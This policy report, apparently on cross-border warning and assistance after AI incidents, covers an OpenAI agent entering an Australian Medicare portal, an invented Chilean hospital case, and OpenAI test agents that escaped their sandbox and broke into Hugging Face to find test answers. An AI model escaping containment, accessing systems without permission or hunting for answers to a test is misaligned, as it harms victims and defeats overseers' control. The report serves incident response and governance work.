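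Australia set up a taskforce to investigate the breach, review other cyber incidents involving AI and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. The inquiry also covers why Australia's security agencies failed to detect the agent. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Government agencies carried out the urgent review mentioned above. Ministers plan to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

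### The case for waiting and the case for speed

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". There is a serious argument for doing this before notifying anyone. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review of billions of runs, and a search on that scale will flag many events that turn out to be harmless. False alarms take up the recipient's staff time, and after several of them a security team may stop treating the sender's messages as urgent. An early message can also be wrong about what the agent took, and a government that repeats the error in public will find it hard to correct. If the message describes an unrepaired weakness, anyone who can read the inbox learns how to get in.

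These reasons justify confirming the intrusion and keeping technical details out of unencrypted email, but not waiting a month to notify the victim. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government system while the people who could repair it did not. Anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. Organisations also delete old logs, so a victim notified late may no longer be able to check the developer's account of what happened.

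The month of validation also saved the Australians very little work. Services Australia still had to confirm the weakness itself, and the government still needed the briefing on 22 September to understand what had happened. An organisation that receives an outsider's report about its systems has to verify it, however carefully it was prepared, so both sides might as well investigate at the same time.

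The known damage from the delay was small. The data consisted of aggregate statistics and internal files, which Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described as not particularly sensitive. No source discussed here reports that a criminal used the same weakness. But only Services Australia could find out whether others had entered the portal, since OpenAI could see only what its own agent had done.

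### Whom to contact, how, and with what

Whoever reports an incident should notify the operator of the affected system first, because the operator can disconnect the system, preserve its logs and repair it. OpenAI was right to write to Services Australia. If the operator is a public body, the country's CSIRT or national cyber coordinator should be notified at the same time, since other agencies may have the same problem. In Australia, one call to the National Cyber Security Coordinator could have prepared all the agencies whose sites the agents had entered.

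Private victims are a harder case because they may not want their government to know about a break-in, and in some countries a newspaper or charity has good reason to fear the authorities. The developer should therefore tell only the victim and offer to involve the national CSIRT. It should contact the CSIRT without waiting for consent only if it cannot reach the victim or if others are in immediate danger.

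The safest channel is a telephone call to someone on duty, followed by a written message. The sender should not count the warning as delivered until a person has acknowledged it. If OpenAI had allowed six hours for an answer and then tried the next contact on a list, it would have discovered the problem with the inbox before 9am Canberra time on the Thursday, and the agency would have gained more than a day.

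How the sender describes the event also affects who reads the message. OpenAI presented its email as a notice about a "security vulnerability", and the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia passed it on to other executives as "a potential vulnerability". Outsiders routinely report flaws to large agencies, and technicians deal with the reports in order. Ministers should hear about an intrusion by a foreign company's AI agent, and they might have heard sooner if the email's subject line had included the word "intrusion".

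A first message needs to contain only what helps the recipient act:

- that an AI system under the sender's control entered the recipient's system, or probably did
- when it happened, with the time zone, and which machines or accounts it involved
- whether the system is still active, and who is stopping it
- what the recipient should do first, such as preserving logs
- what the sender does not yet know
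- a telephone number that someone answers at any hour, and the time of the next update

In the invented case of the Chilean hospital, nobody at the British testing firm read the log until Monday. If an employee had been watching on Friday night, the firm could have sent this within the hour:

> An AI agent we were testing entered your appointment system at about 23.10 Santiago time tonight and changed some records. We stopped it at 23.35. We do not know how many records it changed or whether it copied any. Please keep your server logs and check tomorrow's appointments against a backup. You can reach our duty engineer at this number all night. We will call you again at 6.00.

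The message omits the cause, the model's name and any judgement of severity. The hospital can save Saturday's appointments without them, and the firm can establish them later, along with whether any law required a report.

The sender should send the first message as soon as it has good evidence that its system probably entered or altered someone else's without permission. An engineer who sees a single ambiguous line in a log can take an hour to look for more evidence. A developer reviewing months of old runs can take a day or two per case, since the agent is no longer active, but it should warn each victim when it confirms that victim's case rather than wait until the whole review is complete.

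### From company to company and from company to government

Under a March 2025 agreement, the six AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, can already share information with each other about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats, and capabilities of concern. For example, a member that learns of a new way to defeat a model's safeguards can warn the others in confidence.

Services Australia is not a member and would have received nothing through this agreement, but the agreement could still have helped other victims. If OpenAI had told the other members in August that its agents were getting into public data portals during research tasks, they could have searched their own records for the same behaviour. Orr told the inquiry that Anthropic had looked for Australian cases and found none, and an early alert would let every member run that search sooner. But a developer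 that describes a specific weakness in the Medicare portal to its competitors before it tells Medicare increases the number of people who could exploit it.

The agreement also leaves out every developer outside the Forum, including the Chinese companies and the many smaller firms that run agents on open-weight models.

Direct contact from company to government is the only channel OpenAI used, and it eventually worked. Its main weakness is that the company must find the right office in a foreign bureaucracy. A company that has to notify more than 100 organisations will get some of the addresses wrong. A large developer usually has staff who deal with governments in its main markets, but they are often lobbyists or sales staff, and the developer may have nobody in a smaller country. The simplest improvement is for each government to publish one address for AI incidents and for the developer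 to check in advance that it works.

### Response teams and AI institutes

CSIRTs have the most experience with this kind of message. National teams and many company teams belong to FIRST, a worldwide association of incident response teams, and teams in the Asia-Pacific region also have a regional network, APCERT. Members can ask teams abroad to help find the owner of an attacked system. For the Medicare portal, OpenAI could have contacted Australia's national team or asked the American team for an introduction.

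Notification through computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) needs no new treaty, and a CSIRT can tell a hospital to isolate a server without first establishing why it was attacked. But a developer that belongs to a CSIRT network is not obliged to use it, and a foreign CSIRT cannot order OpenAI to hand over logs. CSIRT staff may also need help to read an agent's transcript, which can contain thousands of steps and the model's explanations of its actions.

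The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could supply some of that expertise. It connects government AI institutes, including those of Australia, Britain and the United States, and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members work on common methods for testing models, and running an urgent alert service would be new to them.

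In the Medicare case, the network would not have made the warning faster. Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, at about the same time as the Prime Minister's office. The American institute had no right to hear from OpenAI, and its resources are modest. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart, in a Project Syndicate commentary published in Slovene by Delo. The institutes would be more useful later, when a CSIRT has contained the incident and wants someone to explain the agent's behaviour.

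### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). At their summit later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

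China's Ministry of Commerce said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who already lead the US-China trade talks, would run an AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry said they had held the first session and that the next would take place before the end of November. On 10 November, Bessent said that a dialogue in Shenzhen would create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

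It is unclear whether that session took place. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen in the third week of November and discussed AI. According to Bessent's 20 November account, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they reached an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement released after the talks included it. Neither report mentions a formal session of the dialogue or a working incident channel. Talks between the presidents about military AI would not by themselves fulfil the September plan, so the channel is best treated as an intention until one of the governments names an office that answers it.

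The two governments had also left the basic terms open. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted the investor Stephen Wu, who asked how the text would define an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, considers unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites in either country a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

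Lee and Hedlin raise the more basic objection that neither government reliably receives the information it would pass on. The United States still has no federal reporting duty for developers, and bills to create one have stalled in Congress. The companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to find and fix safety problems, but the accord does not require them to tell a regulator. The Super Intelligence Force has called for disclosure but has no regulatory powers to enforce it.

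China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share it, including the cyberspace administration, the industry ministry and the planning commission. Lee and Hedlin add that some of these agencies lack technical capacity, while many of the best experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs. Chinese companies also release many open-weight models. Once other people run copies of these models, the developer has little information about incidents to give the government.

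The channel would shorten only the call between the two governments, which is probably the shortest step already. Suppose OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese government portal on 19 June instead of the Medicare portal. OpenAI would first have to notice, which took up to 54 days in the real case. It would then have to decide to tell the US government, although no federal law required it to. US officials would have to conclude that the event met the threshold and call their Chinese counterparts, who would then have to find the portal's operator.

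Triolo concludes that both governments first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. He would also give the channel its own technical staff. Lee and Hedlin's proposals are mostly domestic too. They want Washington to set binding rules for testing and outside audits, and Beijing to close the gap between the agencies with authority and the people with expertise.

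A channel could still be useful before those reforms, because it can carry questions as well as warnings. If Chinese engineers found an American company's agent inside a power grid, Beijing could ask Washington whether it had ordered an attack, and Washington could call the company. The Straits Times cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government could now reassure the other in such a case. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help the two countries establish facts and intentions early, and that they do not have to trust each other first.

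Using the channel this way depends on the other government answering. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, doubts for similar reasons that the two sides would use an AI channel effectively. The Straits Times also notes that the plan does not involve private companies, which would hold nearly all the facts each government would want from the other. The channel is also bilateral, so it would not help Australia or Chile.

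### How many countries are prepared

In November 2026 a group led from Beijing and Cambridge published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, the World Internet Conference's comparison of 24 countries. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. The group used public documents to assess each country on 22 indicators, one of which combines cross-border notification of AI risks, sharing of cases and joint exercises. It placed each country in one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D (lowest).

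| Tier | What a country needs for this indicator |
|---|---|
| S | An agreement with another country to share information on AI risks, a joint warning or guidance with a foreign institution, and a multinational exercise with an AI scenario |
| A | The exercise, and either the agreement or the joint warning |
| B | Any one of the three |
| C | A national response team that belongs to an international or regional network |
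| D | None of these |

Seven of the 24 countries reached tier S or A, which the researchers describe as having "relatively stable arrangements". Fourteen reached those tiers for taking part in international bodies, standards work and shared evaluations, but only six did for reporting incidents and near-misses at home. This fits Lee and Hedlin's argument, because a government that does not collect reports has little to send abroad. The researchers conclude that cooperation is still mostly membership and dialogue, with routine information sharing and exercises at an early stage.

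The figure of seven understates how many countries have some way to pass on a warning, because no country can reach tier A without an exercise. A country that has signed a sharing agreement and issues joint warnings every month stays in tier B if it has never taken part in an exercise. The researchers also warn that they may have missed unpublished arrangements, which is a real possibility for agreements between security agencies. They chose the 24 countries partly because public information was available, and they advise against extending the results to others.

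The scoring is too generous in one respect, because a country earns its tier for having an arrangement or having taken part in an exercise, and nobody checks whether a warning sent on an ordinary night would reach the right person. Services Australia had a disclosure inbox and a 24-hour operations centre, and its government had a national coordinator, yet OpenAI's email waited a day and a half. The assessment stops at 31 August, ten days before the email was sent, so it includes neither the lessons Australia drew from the case nor the US–China plan.

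### Contact points that answer at night

The same researchers propose specialist contact points across borders, with agreed criteria for escalating an incident and deadlines for responding. They would also standardise a few fields in each report, such as the systems involved and the type and severity of harm. The contact points have a precedent in criminal law, where the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime requires each member country to name one that is available at all hours to assist other members' investigations. That network is for police and prosecutors, and a developer cannot use it to warn a victim.

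For AI incidents, both governments and developers would need such a contact point. Australia's would take the call at 2.42am and know how to reach Services Australia's operations centre. OpenAI's would take calls from victims who have found an unfamiliar agent in their network and want to know whose it is. Neither has to be a new institution. A national CSIRT that already works at night could take on the government's role, provided it may alert ministers and the AI institute before full technical confirmation. Confirming the Medicare weakness took until the sixth day, counting the day of the email, and the central offices were still waiting when it was done.

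Small countries may be unable to pay for a night shift, but they could share one through a regional network such as APCERT. Developers have less of an excuse, because a company whose agents run around the clock can afford to always have an engineer on call with the authority to stop an agent.

A published contact number can stop working without anyone noticing, so governments and developers should test each other's contact points. A developer could send an unannounced practice warning in the middle of the night and record how long it takes for a person to reply and for the warning to reach the operator of the system it names and the national coordinator. Australia has a baseline from the Medicare email, which was first read after 35½ hours and reached the coordinator after nine days.

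## Requesting and offering help between states

Even after a warning, a government may depend on another country to provide logs, send specialists or shut down a system. The most detailed international rules for requesting such help come from nuclear safety. A reactor at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later, before Moscow had announced the accident. By 26 September, states had adopted two treaties in Vienna, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them afterwards, and had accepted a much firmer duty to warn than to help.

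### How a state asks for help after a nuclear accident

The nuclear assistance treaty has 131 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. Article 2, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), allows a state that needs help to ask any other party, wherever the accident began. The state can ask directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which must promptly pass the request to states and organisations that may have the right resources. The requesting state must specify the scope and type of help and, where practicable, supply the information others need to judge whether they can give it. If it cannot specify the help, the two sides decide together what to send.

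Deciding together what help is needed would suit AI incidents, because victims often do not know what to ask for. The technicians at the invented Chilean hospital, for example, could not request the British testing firm's command log because they do not know the firm exists. Chile could still call Finland with the attacking machine's address, and the two states could work out the rest by talking.

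Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, a state that receives a request must "promptly decide and notify" the other side whether it is in a position to help, and on what terms. The convention sets no specific deadline and does not require reasons for a refusal. The wording gives little support for reading "in a position" as a test of ability alone, which would require a state with available specialists to send them. The same sentence refers to help that "might be rendered", and the convention describes the decision as each state's own. A state can therefore meet its duty to cooperate by refusing promptly. A quick refusal has some value, since the requesting state can stop waiting and ask another.

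States must also identify, within the limits of their capabilities, experts, equipment and materials that they could lend, and tell the IAEA about them and the terms in advance. The IAEA keeps these offers in a register called RANET. Article 4 requires each state to name a contact point that is available at all times and has authority to make and receive requests and accept offers, a standard that the inbox that received OpenAI's email about Medicare would not have met.

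Under Article 3, the requesting state directs and coordinates the help within its own territory, unless the two sides agree otherwise. A visiting team keeps its own leader, who supervises its staff and equipment in cooperation with the local authorities. When patients travel abroad for treatment, however, the country that treats them coordinates their care. Much of the help after an AI incident would resemble that second arrangement. For example, an engineer in Canada could read an agent's logs for a Chilean hospital without entering Chile, so a treaty on AI would have to settle who directs remote work.

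Both sides must protect any confidential information they receive and use it only for the agreed help. The assisting side must also make every effort to coordinate with the requesting state before telling the public about its help. Australian officials feared that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready, and might have welcomed a similar rule. However, the nuclear rule covers announcements about the assistance, not about the accident.

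Either side may ask in writing to end the help at any time, after consulting the other (Article 11). They must then agree on how to finish it properly. A helper can therefore leave before the work is done, but should not leave abruptly. For an AI incident, finishing properly would include handing over the analysis and closing any accounts the helpers had used in the victim's network. The treaty also has clauses on costs, immunity and claims. If two states disagree about what the treaty requires, they may have to negotiate for a year before either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A state can opt out of both procedures when it joins.

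### The firmer duty to warn

The other treaty, the Early Notification Convention, has 133 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020). It gives governments much less choice (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986).

| | Early Notification Convention | Assistance Convention |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | An accident that releases or may release radioactive material across a border, with possible safety significance for another state | A request from a state that needs help |
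| What the state must do | Notify the states that are or may be affected, and the IAEA, "forthwith" | Decide promptly and reply |
| May it decline? | No | Yes |
| What follows | Information to limit the harm, with updates, and prompt answers to questions as far as reasonably practicable | Help on the agreed terms, if any |

The state has to send what it knows at the time, including an "assumed or established cause", and supplement it later. A similar rule for AI would not have allowed OpenAI's month of validation before it warned Australia. States probably accepted the stricter duty to warn because a warning takes few resources, while the specialists and equipment needed to help may be scarce at home.

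The duty to warn also covers accidents at facilities owned by private companies under the state's jurisdiction or control. Because the government must give the warning, it needs a domestic law that requires the operator to report to it immediately. Under a similar treaty on AI, the United States would need such a law for developers, which it still does not have.

Under Article 3, states "may" give notice of accidents outside the definition but are not required to. The treaty's list of facilities and activities includes any nuclear reactor but does not mention nuclear weapons. When Egypt ratified the treaty, it recorded official declarations by China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States that they were ready to notify the IAEA voluntarily. Governments negotiating over AI would probably want similar freedom for military systems.

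### A draft treaty for disasters of any kind

No general treaty yet obliges every country to seek or consider help after a disaster. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted 18 *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016) that could become one. They cover both natural and human-made disasters.

They set a high threshold, defining a disaster as a calamitous event, or series of events, that causes widespread loss of life, great suffering, mass displacement or large-scale damage, and thereby seriously disrupts the functioning of society. An AI agent that shut down a country's hospitals or electricity for days could meet this definition. The Medicare breach would not, nor would the deletion of several hundred appointments at one Chilean hospital, even if a patient was badly hurt. Many small intrusions might together qualify if their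 combined effect was severe enough.

Under Article 11, the state where a disaster takes place must seek outside help to the extent that the disaster manifestly exceeds its own capacity, which it must assess in good faith. A government with enough doctors and generators but nobody who can interpret an AI agent's logs would have to seek only that expertise abroad. Under the nuclear treaty, a state may ask for help but doesn't have to. The commission chose the word "seek" because "request" might imply that the state had already consented to whatever help arrived.

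Other countries remain free to refuse requests for help. Article 12 lets states, the UN and other potential helpers offer assistance, and the commission's commentary calls such offers "essentially voluntary". The recipient of a specific request must consider it quickly and reply, but a general appeal to the world creates no such duty. The articles could impose this duty on a non-governmental "entity", but the commentary refers to bodies such as the Red Cross, so the duty probably wouldn't apply to an AI developer.

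Outside help requires the affected state's consent, which the state may not withhold arbitrarily (Article 13). A government might, for example, refuse to let foreign engineers into the network of a failing power grid because it fears espionage. According to the commentary, the refusal is not arbitrary if the government can and will deal with the disaster adequately itself, if it has accepted sufficient help from elsewhere, or if the offer breaches the draft's principles, such as impartiality. If the offer meets those principles and no other help is available, there is a "strong inference" that the refusal is arbitrary. Failing to answer within a reasonable time can also count as arbitrary. Instead of refusing, the government could accept the help on conditions, as Article 14 allows, and give the engineers copies of the logs but no access to the grid's controls.

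Under Article 17 of the International Law Commission's draft, either side may end the help at any time after giving appropriate notice, and the two sides must consult on how to end it. This gives them slightly more freedom to withdraw than the nuclear treaty, under which a party formally requests an end to the help.

### Where the disaster negotiations stand

The draft articles are not yet legally binding. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to turn them into a binding instrument by the end of 2027, according to the United Nations' *Protection of persons in the event of disasters*. A working group met in April 2026 to prepare a consolidated text, and the Platform on Disaster Displacement (2026) counted 45 submissions by June, some of them joint. The United Nations has announced that the negotiating conference is due to meet in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with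 two more weeks in August if necessary. The Assembly's legal committee again had the conference on its agenda in October 2026, according to the United Nations.

Governments disagree about how much the treaty should require. China's *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons* would replace the duty to seek help in Article 11 with "may seek", and let each affected state decide whether a disaster exceeds its capacity. China argues that the draft does not explain who decides this. It also cites an Israeli proposal to change "shall" to "should" in seven articles, including Article 11. If states adopted these changes, the treaty would add little to the nuclear model on this point.

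China would also delete the duty to cooperate with the Red Cross and other helpers that are neither states nor the UN. It argues that existing law requires states to cooperate with each other and the UN, but not with private organisations, and that a broader duty could discourage governments from joining the treaty. Russia and Brazil have voiced similar concerns. The deletion would make the treaty less useful after an AI incident, where most potential helpers are private, although the present wording doesn't fit companies well either.

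During the 2025 debate, several delegations supported a broad definition of "disaster" that includes human-made disasters, which would keep the largest AI incidents in scope. None of the 18 draft articles mentions AI.

### What the UN's cyber norms ask for

Most AI incidents of 2026 looked more like computer intrusions than disasters, and the UN has separate norms for intrusions. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 norms for state conduct in cyberspace. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. Under one norm, states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to appropriate requests to reduce malicious activity from their own territory.

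A second group of experts explained the norm in more detail in 2021. A state that receives a request should offer whatever help it can reasonably provide in the circumstances, given its capacity and resources. It may use private companies to do so. Since 2024, governments have also had a UN directory of diplomatic and technical contact points for serious cyber incidents.

The experts described the norms as voluntary and non-binding. A government that ignores Chile's request may face criticism, but departing from the norm does not in itself break a legal rule. The wording also excludes some AI incidents. A control incident has no attacker, so a reluctant government could argue that the incident was not "malicious". It could also argue that a portal for medical statistics is not critical infrastructure, though the experts left each state to decide which of its own infrastructure is critical.

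Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, argue that governments should check whether existing cyber frameworks can handle AI-driven attacks before they write new ones. They judge that AI makes attacks faster, more frequent and available to more people, but does not change their basic nature in the short term. They limit the argument to adversarial use and exclude malfunctions, so it applies well to a criminal who uses a model to attack a foreign bank, but much less to an agent that leaves its test environment on its own. Victims can rarely tell the two apart early on, so requesting help under the cyber norms is a sensible first step in both cases.

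The UN's talks on cyberspace have since moved to a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. France and the Paris Peace Forum convened a discussion on AI, the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*, alongside the body's first substantive plenary. The discussion's stated purpose was to share the benefits of AI for cybersecurity more fairly, since many countries lack the expertise to follow a fast-moving threat.

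### Whether a state must stop harm by a private company

Another of the 11 norms asks states not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. Many international lawyers think it reflects a binding duty. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them. As the International Law Commission recalls, Albania should have notified shipping of the minefield and warned the approaching ships. Lawyers derive from such cases a duty of due diligence, which requires a state that knows of serious harm coming from its territory to take reasonable steps against it.

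Germany, the Netherlands and Finland have stated that this duty applies in cyberspace. Britain, Israel and New Zealand doubt that international law contains such a specific rule. Supporters argue that the principle in the Corfu Channel case is general and that often only the state whose territory is used can stop the harm. Doubters answer that a rule becomes customary law only if states follow it consistently because they believe the law requires it, and that governments chose to call this expectation a voluntary norm. Some also worry that a binding duty would push governments to monitor all network traffic, although the 2021 experts wrote that nobody expects them to.

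International law mostly binds states, so a break-in by a private testing firm's AI agent may not be an "internationally wrongful act". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by a group of international lawyers, applies a different test to such cases, which is whether the act would have violated the victim state's rights if a state had committed it. The manual also requires serious adverse consequences. Leaving a hospital unable to treat patients would probably meet that condition, but copying aggregate medical statistics probably would not.

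If Chile called Finland's government with the address of the attacking machine, Finland would know about the harm and, on its own view of the law, would have to take reasonable steps, such as ordering the cloud company to disconnect the machine. Britain, on its view, could treat the same request as a matter of good conduct rather than a legal duty. Neither government would have been in breach before the call, because neither knew about the harm. Due diligence would also not have helped Australia between June and September unless the US government had known about the Medicare breach. Even where the duty applies, it requires a state to act against the harm, not to send specialists or repair the victim's systems.

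### Ship captains and paid cyber responders

Maritime law already requires private people to help strangers. Under the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a ship's master who learns of people in distress and is able to assist must go to them at full speed. A master who cannot help, or considers it unreasonable or unnecessary, must record the reason in the ship's log. Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each state to impose a similar duty on the masters of ships that fly its flag, as long as they can help without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers.

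The captain of a private ship is bound by the flag state's law, so the flag state has to make the treaty's duty to assist enforceable in that law. The captain does not have to wait for one government to ask another for help. A captain who fails to assist faces up to two years in prison under the law of the United States, which has joined SOLAS but not the Law of the Sea Convention.

After a collision, Article 98 also requires the master to assist the other ship, its crew and its passengers and, where possible, to give the name of their own ship, its port of registry and the nearest port where it will call. This rule fits control incidents well, because the developer's or tester's own system has caused the damage and the victim may not know whose it is. The general duty of rescue would also cover developers that had no part in the incident but could help. That duty protects people, not cargo,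 so a comparable duty for AI would require help for a hospital whose patients were in danger but not for a portal that held only statistics.

The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created a reserve of private security companies that have agreed in advance to respond to serious cyber incidents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the reserve with a budget of €36 million over three years. A member state's cyber crisis authority or computer security incident response team (CSIRT) can request help for organisations in critical sectors, and must receive an answer within 48 hours. The companies can spend any paid hours not needed for emergencies on preparation, such as testing an organisation's defences.

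Governments can send help from the reserve because its companies are already under contract to provide it when an incident occurs. Some countries outside the EU can also use the reserve if they have joined the EU's Digital Europe Programme under an agreement that includes it, but Chile cannot. The companies are security firms, so they can clean and rebuild a network but have no special access to a developer's model or logs.

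### Duties between authorities in the EU

EU law comes closest to requiring states to give each other specific kinds of help, though the help is mainly supervisory. Article 37 of the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services, applies when a company serves several member states, or serves one and has its systems in another. An authority that receives a substantiated request from another member state must assist in proportion to its resources, for example by obtaining information or inspecting the company.

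Under NIS2, an authority that receives a request for help must justify any refusal on one of three grounds: it lacks the legal power, the request is disproportionate to its supervisory tasks, or helping would harm essential interests of national security, public security or defence. It must also consult the other authorities concerned before refusing. The nuclear treaty, by contrast, leaves the decision to the state that receives the request.

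If the hospital were in Spain and the Finnish cloud company had Spanish customers, Spain could ask the Finnish authority to obtain information from the company. NIS2 covers cloud providers, but it does not list AI developers as a separate sector. The directive also requires national CSIRTs to assist each other on request, according to their capacities and powers.

Article 75 of the AI Act sets out a narrower procedure. If a national authority investigating a high-risk AI system cannot get information about the general-purpose model inside it, the authority can ask the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days the information it considers relevant. This would help establish whether the system broke the rules, but it is far too slow for a hospital during an attack. Neither law gives Chile a right to request help or information.

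### When a willing state has nothing to send

None of these instruments was written for AI incidents, and none of the treaties mentions them. The Council of Europe's AI convention of September 2024, which Rice and Lindsey Curtet describe as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its parties must exchange relevant information as appropriate, but it has no procedure for requesting emergency help. The planned US–China incident channel would carry messages but would not oblige either side to assist.

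Even with a treaty, a government might be unable to help because it does not hold what the other state needs. A government can often send its own radiation specialists and measuring equipment after a nuclear accident, but private companies hold the log, the machines and the model from the break-in in Chile. Canada could want to help and answer Chile's request within the hour, yet have nothing to send, and any government researchers it lent would have no records to read.

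An AI version of the Assistance Convention would give Chile a number to call and a right to a prompt answer. Requiring states to list experts and equipment in advance would achieve more, but only if governments first signed contracts with developers and security firms, as the EU has done for its reserve. The disaster treaty would not fill this gap even if China's amendments failed. A binding due diligence rule might get the Finnish machine switched off, but the log would stay in Britain.

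A strict duty to warn would help indirectly. To comply, governments would need reports from developers, and those reports would contain some of the information a foreign victim needs. However, the reports might not include the full logs, and the victim would still need time from the developers' engineers.

The shipmaster's rule would change the most, because states would have to impose the duty to help on the companies themselves. Canada would have to require its developer, and Britain its testing firm, to help when their system endangered lives abroad, unless helping would itself create a serious danger. A company that refused would have to record its reasons, which a regulator or court could examine later. The EU already has some of the necessary powers. Its AI Office can demand information from providers of general-purpose models and fine those that do not supply it, but no rule requires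 the office to use those powers to help a foreign hospital.

The maritime model also has a known weakness. Shipowners can register their ships in countries that enforce the rules poorly, and a developer could move its tests to a country outside the treaty. The largest developers are harder to move, but most of them are in the United States and China, so the rule would apply to few of them unless those two governments joined the treaty.

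## Giving technical help to a victim abroad

The technical help a foreign victim gets depends mostly on what the company behind the agent can do and how soon. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is the best-documented example. OpenAI was testing how well its models attack software when the agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

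The incident was mostly American. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and Hugging Face and the cloud company Modal are based in New York. The agents used a Modal customer's machine along the way, according to Aaj TV's *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent breakouts as hacking probe widens*. Hugging Face also has staff in Paris and users worldwide, and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August mentions affected machines in four cloud regions without naming the countries. The clearest foreign element is the Chinese AI model that Hugging Face used to investigate. The case is therefore weak evidence about the obstacles that a border adds, but it is still good evidence about technical help, which works much the same way at any distance.

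### Who knew what, and when

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into its production systems, mostly over a weekend | Has not noticed |
| 13–15 | Detects the intrusion and starts to contain it | Has not noticed |
| 16 | Publishes an account, without knowing whose agents they were | Can read the account, but does not connect it with its tests |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
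| 19 | | Receives an alert about its test environment and starts stopping the tests |
| 20 | Confirms that OpenAI's evidence matches its own | Finds stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacts the company |
| 21 | | Discloses its role publicly |

The two companies identified the source of the intrusion by comparing credentials. OpenAI's staff found passwords and keys for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored in an account with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after finding that an intruder had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail because OpenAI learned of its role by asking for something the victim had already done.

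OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in touch on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim. If their security teams had exchanged server and account names that day, they might have found the connection three days earlier, provided Hugging Face had already noticed those names. When a supplier reports an AI-driven break-in, any company that runs agents should ask whether its own agents did it, as well as whether its data is safe.

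OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to these missed warnings and to gaps in monitoring. Most of the times and dates given here for OpenAI's conduct come from OpenAI, but Hugging Face confirmed in its account of 16 July that it had detected and investigated the break-in first.

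### Stopping the agents and confirming that they have stopped

The victim can remove an agent from its own network, as Hugging Face did, but only the agent's operator or cloud provider can stop it from coming back or moving on to someone else.

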